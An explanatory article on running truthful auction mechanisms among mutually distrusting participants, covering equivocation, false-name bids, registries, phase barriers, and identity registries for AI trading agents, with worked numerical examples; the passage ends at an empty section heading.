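# Running a mechanism among participants who do not trust each other: registries, equivocation and one message per phase

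## What can go wrong when participants run the mechanism themselves

A mechanism is a rule that maps participants' reports to a decision and payments. In an auction, for example, bidders report what an item is worth to them, and the rule determines who gets it and what the winner pays. Economists use the same framework for deciding on public works, sharing the cost of a service and routing traffic across networks. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rule when each participant has private information and will report whatever serves its own interest.

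Most of this theory assumes a trusted centre that collects the reports, computes the outcome and enforces it. *Distributed Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker, 2007) covers problems where no such centre is available. Its main example is routing between the separately owned networks that make up the Internet. In such cases the participants' own programs have to collect the reports and compute the outcome, and whoever owns a program can change it.

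*Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) collects cases in which people did change them. A computer that receives data over TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, can acknowledge packets before the sender has sent them, and so get data faster than its fair share. Some volunteers in Seti@home, a project that used home computers to search for extraterrestrial signals, uploaded junk labelled as finished work to climb a leader board. On the file-sharing network Kazaa, a modified program that claimed a high participation score for its user eventually crowded out the regular one.

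### The mechanism when a centre runs it

Suppose two network gateways, G1 and G2, each sell one unit of bandwidth. Three bidders, X, Y and Z, value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the rules allow each bidder at most one. The highest bidder gets G1's unit, the second highest gets G2's, and both pay the highest losing bid. If all three bid their true values, X and Y win and pay 60 each, so X gains 100 − 60 = 40 and Y gains 80 − 60 = 20.

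A participant's type is its private information, here the value it places on a unit. A mechanism is strategyproof if reporting one's true type is best whatever the others report. Any bid above 60 wins X one unit at a price of 60, and any bid below 60 wins nothing. X's bid therefore affects whether X wins but not the price of the unit, and no bid earns X more than 40.

The gateway rule is an instance of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which works for any set of possible choices and not only for auctions. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, give the general form. Fix one participant, i, with type θᵢ and report rᵢ, and write vᵢ(k, θᵢ) for the value of choice k to i. Let W(k) be the total value that all the *other* participants report for k. The mechanism selects the choice k* that maximises total reported value, vᵢ(k,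 rᵢ) + W(k), and i pays

pᵢ = max W − W(k*),

where max W is the most that the others could have had if i had stayed away. The payment is the loss that i's presence causes to everyone else. Without X, bidders Y and Z would win and have 140 between them. With X present they have 80, so X pays 60.

The proof that this rewards truth takes a few lines. What i ends up with is its true value for the choice minus its payment:

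vᵢ(k*, θᵢ) + W(k*) − max W.

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so i cannot change it. The first two terms are i's true value plus the others' reported value. The mechanism maximises the same sum with rᵢ in place of θᵢ, so the two sums are equal when i reports rᵢ = θᵢ. A truthful report therefore makes the mechanism pick the choice that is best for i, and no false report can do better. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (Apt, Arbab and Ma, 2018) gives the proof for all Groves mechanisms, in which any function of the others' reports can replace max W.

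This argument relies on the centre computing max W without help from i and using the same report from i in every part of the calculation. Neither is guaranteed without a centre.

### Two messages from one bidder

In the distributed version, each participant has a process, a program that does that participant's share of the work and exchanges messages with the other processes. The bidders' processes send their bids to both gateways. Each gateway's process applies the rule to the bids it has received and hands over its unit according to the result. The work has phases, such as registration, bidding, computation and payment, and each phase must end for everyone before the next begins. If a gateway starts computing before Z's bid arrives, it will find no losing bid and set the wrong price.

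How hard it is to end a phase depends on the network. In a synchronous network, messages arrive within a known time limit. Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999), in *Distributed Games*, for example, divide time into rounds and assume that every message arrives within a fixed number of them. A gateway can then detect that something has gone wrong if it has received nothing from Z by the deadline. In an asynchronous network, messages eventually arrive but there is no such limit, so a slow process looks the same as one that is deliberately silent. Apt and colleagues build their system, in which registries relay the messages, for an asynchronous network with no common clock.

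Digital signatures help with part of the problem. A signature is a string that the sender computes from a message using a secret key, and anyone can check it against the sender's public key. If Z signs its bid, a process that relays the bid cannot alter it without detection, but can still discard it. Signing also does not limit how many different messages a sender can sign.

Now let X's process send the bid 100 to G1 and the bid 70 to G2, while everyone else behaves honestly.

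| Gateway | Bids it receives | Its ranking | Its unit goes to | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X 100, Y 80, Z 60 | X, Y, Z | X, as highest bidder | 60 |
| G2 | X 70, Y 80, Z 60 | Y, X, Z | X, as second highest | 60 |

Both gateways apply the rule correctly to the bids they receive. G2 ranks Y first and leaves G1 to serve Y, but G1 has already given its unit to X, so Y gets nothing. Suppose X values a second unit at 70. Its two units are then worth 170, it pays 120, and it earns 50 instead of 40. Y loses the 20 it would have earned, and the total value of the allocation falls from 180 to 170. Each gateway still collects 60, so neither seller can tell from its revenue that anything is wrong.

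This is equivocation, which means sending different messages to different peers when the protocol requires the same message for all. No single bid could have had this result, because the rule never gives one bidder two units, whatever the list of bids. Ties aside, a single bid above 80 wins X the unit at G1 and earns it 40, a bid between 60 and 80 wins it the unit at G2 and also earns it 40, and a bid below 60 wins and earns nothing. Strategyproofness requires only that no other *single* report earns a bidder more than the truth, so the gateway rule remains strategyproof even though X gains by equivocating.

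The gain from equivocating depends on the other bids. If 100 is the highest bid, sending 70 to G2 never leaves X worse off, because X either wins a second unit for less than 70 or gets the same result as it would have by bidding honestly. But suppose Y had bid 120 and Z 80. An honest X would have come second and bought G2's unit at 80, for a profit of 20. With a bid of 70 at G2, X comes third there and buys nothing. Equivocating is therefore a gamble if X knows nothing about its rivals, but if X has seen their bids, it can choose to equivocate only when that raises its profit.

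### What honest behaviour has to include

Yang, Peng and colleagues, who design distributed auctions for wireless spectrum, describe how, without a centre, each participant's strategy covers communication and computation as well as the bid. *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) formalises this by defining a distributed mechanism as an outcome rule g, a set of strategies open to each participant, and a suggested strategy s, which is in effect the program the designer would like everyone to run. It specifies what a process reveals about its participant's type, which messages from others it passes on, and which calculations it performs and sends.

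The mechanism is a faithful implementation if s is an ex post Nash equilibrium. That is, for every participant i, every alternative strategy s′ᵢ and every combination of types θ,

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(s′ᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ),

where uᵢ is i's utility and the subscript −i stands for everyone except i. In words, nobody gains by deviating alone, even knowing everyone's type, provided the others follow the suggested strategy. One combination of types at which somebody gains is enough to break the condition. The values 100, 80 and 60 do so for the gateways.

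Faithfulness has three parts, one for each kind of action:

- *Incentive compatibility*: no participant gains by departing from what the suggested strategy has it reveal about its type.
- *Communication compatibility*: no participant gains by departing from the suggested forwarding of other participants' messages.
- *Algorithm compatibility*: no participant gains by departing from the suggested computation.

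All of these incentives have to hold in the same equilibrium. It would not be enough to show that participants do best by forwarding messages honestly if everyone computes honestly, and that they do best by computing honestly in another equilibrium where they forward messages differently.

Ex post Nash equilibrium is weaker than strategyproofness because it protects an honest participant only while the others follow the protocol. Shneidman and Parkes regard this weakening as unavoidable without a centre. The other participants now carry out the rules themselves, and honesty seems unlikely to remain the best policy no matter how they do it. Shneidman and Parkes also assume that a participant with nothing to gain from deviating will follow the suggested program. The designer still needs to start from a strategyproof rule because, as Parkes and Shneidman point out, no other rule has a faithful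 implementation in ex post Nash equilibrium.

Equivocation resembles a false report, but Shneidman and Parkes's definitions place it under algorithm compatibility rather than incentive compatibility. They count an action as revealing information only if it is consistent, meaning that a participant of some single type, true or false, would have sent all of the same messages under the suggested strategy. They add in a footnote that this excludes giving different information to different neighbours. No type sends 100 to one gateway and 70 to the other. By their definitions, an action is computational if it can bring about an outcome that no single report could produce, even if the participant has calculated nothing. So as long as nothing forces X's two messages to agree, sending a bid to two gateways is a computational action, and it fails algorithm compatibility. The usual proof for a VCG mechanism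 becomes available again only once the protocol guarantees consistency by some other means.

Computer scientists have studied consistency for decades, mostly without asking about truth. In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals, some of whom may be traitors, must agree by messenger on whether to attack. In the classic version, a general's vote is correct if all the others receive the same vote, whatever the general privately thinks. Shneidman adds a queen, who orders the generals to vote for attack only if they expect it to succeed, and a third general, who expects success but also expects to lose a beloved horse. This general can send everyone the same false vote, "retreat". Classic agreement protocols allow this, and only an incentive can prevent it. Or the general can vote truthfully but lie about what the other two have said. They will notice a contradiction, but with three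 generals and unsigned messages they cannot work out who caused it, and they never reach agreement. A distributed mechanism has to prevent both kinds of lie. VCG payments prevent the consistent lie, provided that something else prevents the inconsistent one.

### Six ways to deviate

Besides equivocating, X's process might do five other things. Some require X to have a particular position in the network, such as one where Z's messages reach the gateways through X. The payoffs below assume that everyone else is honest.

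| Deviation | What X's process does | X earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bids 100 at both gateways | 40 |
| False report | Bids 70 at both gateways | 40 |
| Altered forwarding | Passes on Z's bid as 10 instead of 60 | 90 |
| False computation | Reports that Y and Z would have only 80 between them without X | 100 |
| Equivocation | Bids 100 at G1 and 70 at G2 | 50 |
| Silence | Does not tell Z about the sale | 100 |
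| Lateness | Waits to see the other bids, then equivocates because it pays | 50 |

A strategyproof rule by itself deals with only one deviation in the table, the false report, which is also the only one that earns X nothing extra. Altered forwarding and false computation both manipulate the term max W, which X could not affect in the proof above. For false computation, suppose the participants' processes share the work of finding the best allocation, both with X and without X. Parkes and Shneidman observe that X will always want the search for the best allocation *without* X to go badly. If it goes badly enough, the best allocation anyone finds is the actual one with X removed, in which Y has a unit and nobody has the other. Then max W is 80 instead of 140, the others appear to lose nothing from X's presence, and X pays 80 − 80 = 0.

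A participant can gain as much by withholding a message as by lying. Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*, imagine an auctioneer in a large network who asks three direct neighbours to spread word of the auction. The auctioneer receives only three bids, one from each neighbour, because each wants to win and sees no reason to invite competition. In the gateway example, if Z can hear of the sale only from X, and X doesn't pass on the news, two bidders remain for two units, so there is no losing bid and the price is zero. Neither gateway has any sign that a third bidder existed.

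Lateness differs from the other problems because the message itself may be correct. A process can delay a bid, a message it should relay or the result of a calculation, so lateness affects all three compatibilities. Delaying a single honest report to a strategyproof mechanism would be harmless, because knowing the other bids does not change the best bid. Delay helps X when combined with equivocation, because X can see the other bids first and no longer has to gamble.

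The table lists only X's own payoffs, as an economist would. Distributed computing is traditionally more pessimistic and allows for Byzantine processes, which may behave arbitrarily whether or not they gain. Its protocols are guaranteed to work as long as at most t of the n processes are Byzantine. With unsigned messages, the classic limit on t for reaching agreement is (n − 1)/3 rounded down, which is zero for three generals. A rational process deviates only to improve its own outcome. Seen from outside, its deviations are a subset of Byzantine behaviour, but Shneidman and Parkes (2004) argue for treating them separately. They are predictable, and the designer can remove the incentive for them. Byzantine protocols also need a minimum number of processes that obey unconditionally, while in an auction every bidder may be ready to cheat.

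The rational model can fail because it relies on the designer being right about the participants' motives. Suppose X valued the second unit at only 50. Equivocating would then leave X worse off by 10 and Y worse off by 20, so a rational X would not do it. A competitor who wants Y off the network might accept that loss of 10. In their peer-to-peer paper, Shneidman and Parkes class participants who accept a loss in order to hurt others as irrational, along with those who cannot work out their best strategy because the calculation is too hard. Incentives alone do not protect a mechanism against either group.

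### Bids that pass through a rival's hands

The relaying problem is the oldest of these in the literature on distributed mechanisms, and it has a partial solution. The simplest example, which Apt and colleagues take from the chapter by Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker, is a second-price auction for one item, run by processes connected in a ring. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The processes pass round a message containing the top two bids so far, and each process updates it in turn.

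With the same three bidders and a single unit for sale, suppose the message travels from Y to Z to X. It reaches X with the bids 80 and 60. X should replace them with 100 and 80, pay 80 and earn 20. Instead X writes 100 and 1, pays 1 and earns 99. X's own bid is still truthful. Apt and colleagues note that this trick works at least when the cheat bids last. A cheat can erase earlier bids, but later bidders repair some of the damage. If Z came after X, it would find 100 and 1 and, following the protocol, put its own 60 in second place, so X would pay 60.

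Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a network with an honest centre that most participants can reach only through other participants. Their solution requires the network to be 2-connected, meaning it stays connected if any single node drops out. Every participant then has two paths to the centre that share no intermediate node. Suppose that types are strings of k bits, all equally likely. The protocol runs as follows.

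1. The participant draws a random string y₁ of k bits.
2. It computes y₂ as the exclusive or (XOR) of y₁ and its type, which means that it flips those bits of y₁ where the type has a 1.
3. It sends y₁ along one path and y₂ along the other.
4. The centre takes the XOR of the two strings, which gives back the type, and runs the ordinary mechanism.
5. If the messages that reach the centre could not have come from participants who followed the protocol, for instance because one is missing, the centre takes no action and everyone gets zero.

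A dishonest relay on the first path cannot expect to gain by dropping or changing the string. If it drops the string, the centre notices and nobody gets anything, and in this model no outcome is worth less than zero to anyone. If it changes the string, the centre cannot detect the change, because any two strings of k bits combine into a valid type. But the relay does not know how the change will affect Y's report. If Y's type is 10 and Y draws 01, the second string is 11. A relay that changes 01 to 00 makes the centre compute 11, which raises Y's report. If Y's type were 11, the same change would lower the report to 10. The relay sees only a random string and cannot tell these cases apart. Since all types are equally likely, the altered reports have the same distribution as the true ones, and the relay's expected payoff does not change. Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Using Redundancy to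 Improve Robustness of Distributed Mechanism Implementations*, also explain that the second path exposes a dropped message and the encoding makes it useless to change one.

If some types are more likely than others, the second half of the argument fails. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a participant's value is high with probability 3/4 and low with probability 1/4, and is sent as a single bit. A relay that substitutes a random bit cuts the chance of a high rival bid from 3/4 to 1/2. To prevent this, they use a two-bit code in which 11, 01 and 10 all stand for the high value and only 00 stands for the low one, and the participant picks at random among the strings for its type. All four strings are then equally likely, so the earlier argument applies again. They use codes of this sort to show that a centre can achieve over any 2-connected network any outcome it could achieve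 with directly connected participants.

This result is strong, but it rests on conditions that an open network may not meet. The designer has to know how types are distributed to build the code. The guarantee is also weaker than the ex post condition above because it concerns expected payoffs, and a relay that happened to know Y's type would know which bits to flip. Two relays, one on each path, could find out the type by combining their strings. For ring networks, Monderer and Tennenholtz state a further theorem that covers coalitions, using random keys that the centre sends first, but they only sketch the proof. If the network is not 2-connected, some node must lie on both paths. Shneidman and Parkes show in the peer-to-peer paper that a rational participant at that node can break the scheme. They suggest that the centre could sign its messages and demand signed receipts, so that it could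 catch and punish a node that drops or changes messages.

For the two gateways, the more serious limitation is the assumption of an honest centre. X cannot equivocate to a single recipient, because any two strings it sends combine into one report. When there are two recipients, X can send G1 a pair of strings that combine to 100 and G2 a pair that combine to 70. X then gets both units, even if every relay forwards all four strings unaltered.

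## Registering participants and fixing the list

A rule of one message per phase would stop X from bidding 100 at G1 and 70 at G2, but it would not stop X from registering a second process, X′, which bids 70 at both gateways while X bids 100 at both. Each process would send everyone the same single bid, so neither would break the rule. Because the limit of one unit per bidder applies to each registered name, X could win two units this way. Suppose Y values a unit at 62 instead of 80. Under one name, X would win one unit at a price of 60 and earn 40. Under two names, X would win both units at 62 each and earn 170 − 124 = 46.

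The trick is not always profitable. If Y bids 80, X′ loses and only pushes the price up from 60 to 70. Extra names also undermine protocols that tolerate up to t Byzantine processes, because those protocols count names too. With four honest processes and one dishonest one, n is 5 and the classic limit for unsigned messages is t = 1. If the dishonest participant registers again, n is 6 and the limit is still 1, but two of the processes are now dishonest.

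When one participant uses several identities, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, and auction theorists call the resulting bids false-name bids. The rule of one message per phase means little until someone settles who counts as one participant.

### From application to final list

Registration starts with an eligibility check. In the system that Apt and colleagues built, a participant applies to a local registry, which may check, for example, whether the applicant's IP address lies in its area. This keeps outsiders out but does little to show whether one person has applied several times. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews stricter checks. A registry can limit the number of names per IP address, but the limit has to be high because many people may share one address. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard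 for programs, can at best stop a program from registering thousands of names, and a person can still register three by hand. Requiring a social security number would identify people properly, but Conitzer and Yokoo expect that it would drive most users away. Limits that suffice against spam are often too loose for an auction, where a cheat may need only two names.

The registry then gives each accepted participant a unique name, so that nobody credits Y's bid to Z. If it also records a public key for each name, the others can check the signatures on bids. Each participant must then guard its secret key, because whoever steals Z's key can bid as Z. Neither measure limits X to one identity, because a program can generate a new key in a fraction of a second.

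Registration also has to end. Apt and colleagues allow for a deadline on the clock in the participant's region, a minimum number of participants at each registry or overall, or a combination of these. A deadline guarantees an end but shuts out anyone whose application is slow to arrive. A minimum guards against an auction with too few bidders, but registration may never end, or X may fill the empty places with false names. Under either rule, registration should close before bidding opens. *Cheating by Duplication* (Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy, 2017) points out that an agent that can wait before posing as two will collect information first and have more influence on the result.

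A deposit puts a price on each name. If the registry keeps the money as a fee, registering an extra name is worthwhile only when it brings in more than the fee, but the fee also deters honest participants who expect to gain little. If the deposit is refundable, someone who registers a false name and follows the rules loses only the use of the money for a while. A refundable deposit works better against people who win under a false name and then disappear without paying.

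Finally, the registry publishes the names and keys it has accepted. This list fixes n, identifies the senders each process must wait for, and lets participants compare their copies. It also makes collusion easier, because participants can see who their rivals are. In the system of Apt and colleagues, bidding starts without such a list, and a process can determine the number and names of the others only once everyone's type has arrived.

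### Two names for one bidder

Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which a false name defeats the VCG mechanism even though there is no per-bidder limit to evade. Two items are for sale. L values the pair at 100, M values it at 80, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, L wins and pays 80.

Now M registers as M₁ and M₂ and bids 80 for one item under each name. Splitting the items between the two names gives a reported value of 160, against 100 from giving both to L, so both names win. M₁ pays 20 because its presence reduces the others' reported value from L's 100 to M₂'s 80, and M₂ pays 20 by the same calculation. M gets a pair worth 80 for 40 and earns 40. The seller receives 40 instead of 80, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

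M could not have done this under one name, because beating L would have meant bidding more than 100 for the pair and paying 100 for something worth 80 to M. The proof that VCG rewards truthful reports assumes that a participant cannot change the others' reports. Here M also controls M₂'s report, and inflating that bid lowers M₁'s payment.

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call an auction false-name-proof if each bidder does best by bidding truthfully under a single name, whatever the others do. They prove that no auction for several items can be both false-name-proof and always efficient, meaning that it allocates the items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible. Their argument works with the numbers above if M values each item at 40 and the pair at 80.

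1. Suppose two separate bidders each want one item and value it at 80, while L bids 100 for the pair. An efficient auction serves the two bidders. Either of them would still win with any value above 20, and the auction cannot charge a bidder more than its reported value. So it cannot charge either of them more than 20, or that bidder would understate its value.
2. Suppose instead that a single bidder values each item at 80 and the pair at 160. An efficient auction gives this bidder both items. It cannot charge more than 40, or the bidder would pose as two people and pay 20 under each name.
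3. M, with a value of 40 for each item, should lose to L. But M can report 80 for each item, get the pair for at most 40, and earn at least 40. Truthful bidding is therefore not best for M.

Yokoo and colleagues show, however, that bidders never gain from using false names under VCG if a new bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This is true when the items are gross substitutes, meaning that if the price of one item rises, no bidder drops another item whose price has stayed the same. Identical units meet the condition if each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

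Bandwidth from the two gateways fits this description. X gained from a false name only because the rules allowed one unit per bidder. If X could report 100 for one unit and 70 for a second, and Y and Z bid 62 and 60, VCG would sell X both units for 62 + 60 = 122. X would then earn 48 under one name, compared with 46 under two.

A bidder can profit from using a false name even when every bidder values extra items less and less. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives an example, in which the false name is profitable because the combined valuation of the other bidders lacks this property.

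### Designing around false names

The crudest remedy is to sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. L then wins the pair for 80, and bidding under extra names can only raise the price a bidder pays. But the gateways could no longer serve two different bidders.

Yokoo's Minimal Bundle auction wastes less. When each bidder wants one particular bundle, the auction takes bids from highest to lowest and gives each bidder its bundle if the items are still free. Each winner pays the highest rival bid for an overlapping bundle. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, a bidder wins items A and B for 70, because one rival has bid 70 for a bundle that includes B and another has bid 50 for A alone. If the winner had used two names, it would have paid 50 for A and 70 for B.

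*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a theorem that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value, or a fifth for nine items. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that VCG can keep a reasonable guarantee in some settings even when bidders use false names. Voting is harder to protect. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, with two options, the best false-name-proof rule adopts an option if the vote is unanimous and otherwise flips a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

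A registry can avoid much of this loss by checking identities after the bids are in, and only where they matter, as Conitzer proposes in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*. In the example with L, the registry asks both M₁ and M₂ for proof of identity. M can provide it for only one of them. The registry strikes out the other, and the remaining bid of 80 for a single item loses to L's 100. The exact condition is that the registry must check at least two names in every set of bids that one participant could profitably have submitted under several names. Many losing bidders can stay anonymous, but the registry has to recognise forged documents and recalculate each time it strikes out a name. It also cannot stop M from asking a friend to submit one of the bids. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion that is easier because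 a new email address is cheap.

Some attacks use a name that its owner intends to abandon. Suppose one bidder offers 100 for items A and B together and another offers 40 for A. A third bidder who wants only B, and values it at 20, would lose by bidding honestly, because 40 + 20 is less than 100. But this bidder can offer 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. VCG charges 40 for A and nothing for B. The bidder then abandons the first name without paying for A or collecting it, and keeps B. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies auctions that resist this attack as well. A deposit makes the attack lose money if the abandoned name forfeits more than 20.

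### When nobody knows how many participants there are

Without a registry, participants in a network may not know how many others to expect, and a cheat can exploit this. *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (Afek, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that each want a particular result but never prefer failure to a valid one. An agent can duplicate itself by answering some neighbours under one name and the rest under another. An honest agent that detects cheating aborts, ending the run with no outcome (written ⊥). A cheat therefore risks losing the result it wants, but only if the others can tell that there are too many names.

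Suppose agents who each want to be leader draw lots for the role, knowing that the number of agents, n, is 10 or 11 with equal probability. If n is 10, a cheat with two names has 2 chances in 11. If n is 11, the others count 12 names and abort. Cheating therefore lowers an agent's overall chance of becoming leader from 9.5% to 1/11, or 9.1%. If n could also be 12, with all three sizes equally likely, cheating would raise that chance from 9.1% to 11.6%. This agrees with a general result reported by Afek, Mansour and colleagues that when all sizes from α to β are equally likely, leader election has an equilibrium exactly when β ≤ α + 1.

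Other tasks tolerate more uncertainty about n, such as a lottery in which the agents add up everyone's random numbers and divide by k, and the remainder decides the winner. Nobody who is missing even one of the numbers can predict the result. For tasks of this kind, an equilibrium exists if β ≤ 2α − 1, for example if everyone knows that n lies between 10 and 19, but none exists if n has no upper limit. In the proof in *Cheating by Duplication*, the cheat impersonates a large part of the network. Its imaginary agents collect everyone's numbers before the honest agents have them all, so the cheat can work out the result and then change what it sends. The cheat has to invent about as many agents as really exist, so a tight upper limit on n would expose it. A lottery to break ties between bids is a task of this kind, but an auction is not, because a high bid makes some outcomes more likely than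 others.

Everyone can count the names on a published list and take the total as n, but the equilibria that Afek, Mansour and colleagues describe for a known n require the number of real participants. The two numbers match only if the eligibility check limits each participant to one name.

### When the registry shows different lists

The registry can equivocate too. With the original values of 100, 80 and 60, it might send G1 the full list but leave X off the list it sends to G2. All three bidders send their true values to both gateways, which are also honest. G1 ranks X, Y and Z in that order and sells its unit to X for 60. G2 ignores X as an unregistered process, ranks Y first and Z second, and gives its unit to Z for nothing, because it sees no losing bid. Each gateway leaves Y for the other to serve, so Y gets nothing.

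Participants can catch this by comparing lists before they bid, and abort if the lists differ. They only need to exchange cryptographic hashes of the lists, which are short strings that in practice differ whenever the lists differ. The comparison must not depend on the registry, because a registry that relays every message between the gateways could falsely report to each of them that the other's hash matches its own.

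If the participants learned each other's keys from the list, their signatures do not solve the problem, because the registry can put a key of its own beside G1's name. They need to compare lists over a separate channel or use keys they already knew. If the registry has to sign each list together with the auction number, anyone who holds two different lists for the same auction can prove that it cheated. A public log makes it more likely that someone will hold both.

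### Registries for AI agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registries of AI agents that trade on their owners' behalf. Each public blockchain has one registry, so everyone can read the same list. An owner registers an agent by calling a function that assigns it the next free number. The owner need not supply a file describing the agent at that point or pay a deposit, and the standard sets no limit on agents per owner. The registry shows which wallet controls an agent but not who controls the wallet, and Sybil attacks can still inflate reputations, as acknowledged in the specification. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between the launch in January 2026 and 13 May. One transaction registered 182 agents, and 1% of the wallets on Ethereum owned 58.5% of the agents there. Some large holders are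 platforms that register agents for other people, so this does not prove that a few operators run them all. The ratings are stronger evidence of false names. Depending on the blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the rating accounts as part of coordinated Sybil activity.

AgentKit, from the identity company World, ties agents to people. According to Browserbase, whose service accepts it, an operator passes a one-time biometric check that they are a unique human, then registers a wallet for the agent. Services learn that a person is behind the agent but not which person. To enforce one bid per person, an auction would also have to recognise when two wallets belong to the same person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes making this possible by limiting each person to one root credential and visibly linking each agent to its principal, the person it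 acts for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through registered companies, and anyone dealing with an agent could check its signature against the registry's record of public keys. This would help establish who is responsible for a bid, but an operator with several companies could still enter several bids.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI agents are distinct entities. Proof of personhood does not work for agents, because an operator can copy one at almost no cost. The problem is easier in an auction, where only the people or firms for whom the agents bid need to be counted.

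## Sending every message through a trusted registry

The simplest way to stop X from bidding 100 at G1 and 70 at G2 is to have X send its bid only through a registry that everyone trusts. The registry then sends the same copy to all the others. Apt and colleagues built a system with such registries, but they state the one-message-per-phase rule only for the results that processes compute, not for the bids.

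### How the system fits together

The software is a stack of layers, each of which communicates only with its neighbours.

- *Low-level communication* gives every process a unique name and delivers messages, though not necessarily in the order of sending.
- *Termination detection* works out when a phase has ended.
- *High-level communication* contains the local registries. It lets a process sign in, broadcast to all participants or send a message to a chosen few.
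- The *player process* acts for one participant. It sends the participant's type and computes the decision and payments.
- The *user interface* lets the participant register, enter a type and see the payment, and nothing else.

To join, a process contacts a server at a publicised address, so Z does not depend on X for news of the sale. The server checks the newcomer's credentials and assigns it a local registry. If the registry accepts the process, it sends the newcomer the address of a host that will carry its messages. Apt and colleagues also call these hosts gateways, but they only forward messages, so the name "relay hosts" avoids confusion with G1 and G2. Messages between two participants never pass through a third participant's process, so X never handles Z's bid and cannot change it from 60 to 10.

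The payments are set out in a tax scheme, a list of who pays how much to whom. A process draws it up by matching the participants who owe money with those who should receive it. For the gateways, X pays 60 to G1 and Y pays 60 to G2. In many mechanisms the payments do not balance, so the system includes a tax collector, a process that receives either the surplus or claims for any shortfall, and announces the total. The closest comparable design is in Petcu, Faltings and Parkes's *M-DPOP* (2008), where a bank is the only central authority. According to Apt and colleagues, that bank computes the taxes, whereas their collector only adds up what it receives. Every process can work out what the total should be, so the announcement would reveal that a payment was missing, but not who had failed to make it.

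### Knowing when everyone has finished

Apt and colleagues separate the phases by distributed termination detection so that a gateway cannot compute the price before Z's bid arrives. A phase has terminated when no message is in transit and every process is passive, meaning that it will do nothing more unless a message arrives. After sending its bid, a process waits passively and stores incoming bids until the system reports termination. Programmers call this a barrier, because no process can enter the next phase until all have finished the current one.

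Apt and colleagues leave the details of their algorithm, Back To The Future, to a separate report. Like others of its type, it sends special messages, called tokens, around the network. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) explains a classic method of this type.

1. Each process keeps a count of the messages it has sent minus those it has received.
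2. When one process, the initiator, is passive, it sends a white token round a ring that includes every process.
3. Each process holds the token until it is passive itself. It then adds its count to the token's, resets its own to zero and passes the token on.
4. A process that has received a message since the token's last visit turns the token black.
5. If the token comes back white and the total is zero, the phase has ended. Otherwise the initiator sends out a new white token.

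Suppose Z has sent its bid to the four other processes and all but G1 have received it. The counts add up to 4 − 3 = 1, so the phase stays open. The colour guards against counts that cancel by accident. The token may count a message's arrival before its sending, and the resulting −1 could cancel the +1 from another message still in transit.

This guarantees that G1 has every bid that was sent, but not that every process sent one, because a process can be passive without bidding. Apt and colleagues therefore add a deadline. When it passes, each registry lists which of its processes have not sent a bid and tells the other registries to leave them out. A process that bids on time can still hold up everyone else, without crashing, by never becoming passive.

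Crashes are also difficult because, according to Fokkink and colleagues, detecting termination despite them generally requires a perfect failure detector, which eventually reports every crash and never reports a false one. Designers can build such a detector if they know upper limits on message delays and on how long processes take to act. Apt and colleagues assume an asynchronous network, which has no such limits, but they also assume that a message to a failed process will return to its sender after a finite time, which in effect assumes a perfect failure detector. Algorithms that tolerate crashes are also easy to get wrong. Fokkink and colleagues found a subtle bug in a crash-tolerant algorithm from an earlier version of their own paper when they analysed it with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

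### A lock on reading

When a process signs in, its registry loads a locking policy, which sets the conditions for reading and sending messages. The standard policy blocks a process from reading anything until it has broadcast its own type, so X can no longer see the bids of 80 and 60 before it sends its own.

Apt and colleagues use a different policy for mechanisms in which participants report one after another. Process j can read only the types sent by lower-numbered processes, and it cannot send its own type until all j − 1 of those have arrived.

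The standard lock ensures that X has sent a bid before it reads the others, but not that X sends only one. Processes can also send messages to chosen recipients, and Apt and colleagues state no limit on doing this with bids. X could broadcast 100, read the other bids when the lock opens, and then send 70 to G2 alone before the phase closes. The design does not specify which of the two bids G2 should use. The user interface does not let X do this, but Apt and colleagues accept that participants may run altered processes.

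### A fast process that lies

In the basic version of the system, a process need not compute the result itself. Once bidding has closed, it checks whether a decision and tax scheme have arrived from another process, and stops checking when 100 milliseconds pass without a message. If a result has arrived, the process adopts it. If not, it computes the result and sends it out. The fastest process can thus save the others work. In a sample five-player auction that Apt and colleagues describe, only one fast player computed the tax scheme.

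The drawback is that nobody checks the result. Suppose X bids its true value and sends the same bid to everyone, but alters its process to send out results the moment bidding closes. It sends G1 a decision that gives G1's unit to X and G2's to Y, and sends G2 a decision that gives G2's unit to X and G1's to Y. Both decisions set the price at zero. Each gateway has the correct bids but never applies the rule to them, so X gets two units, worth 170 to it, for nothing.

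### Distributed policing

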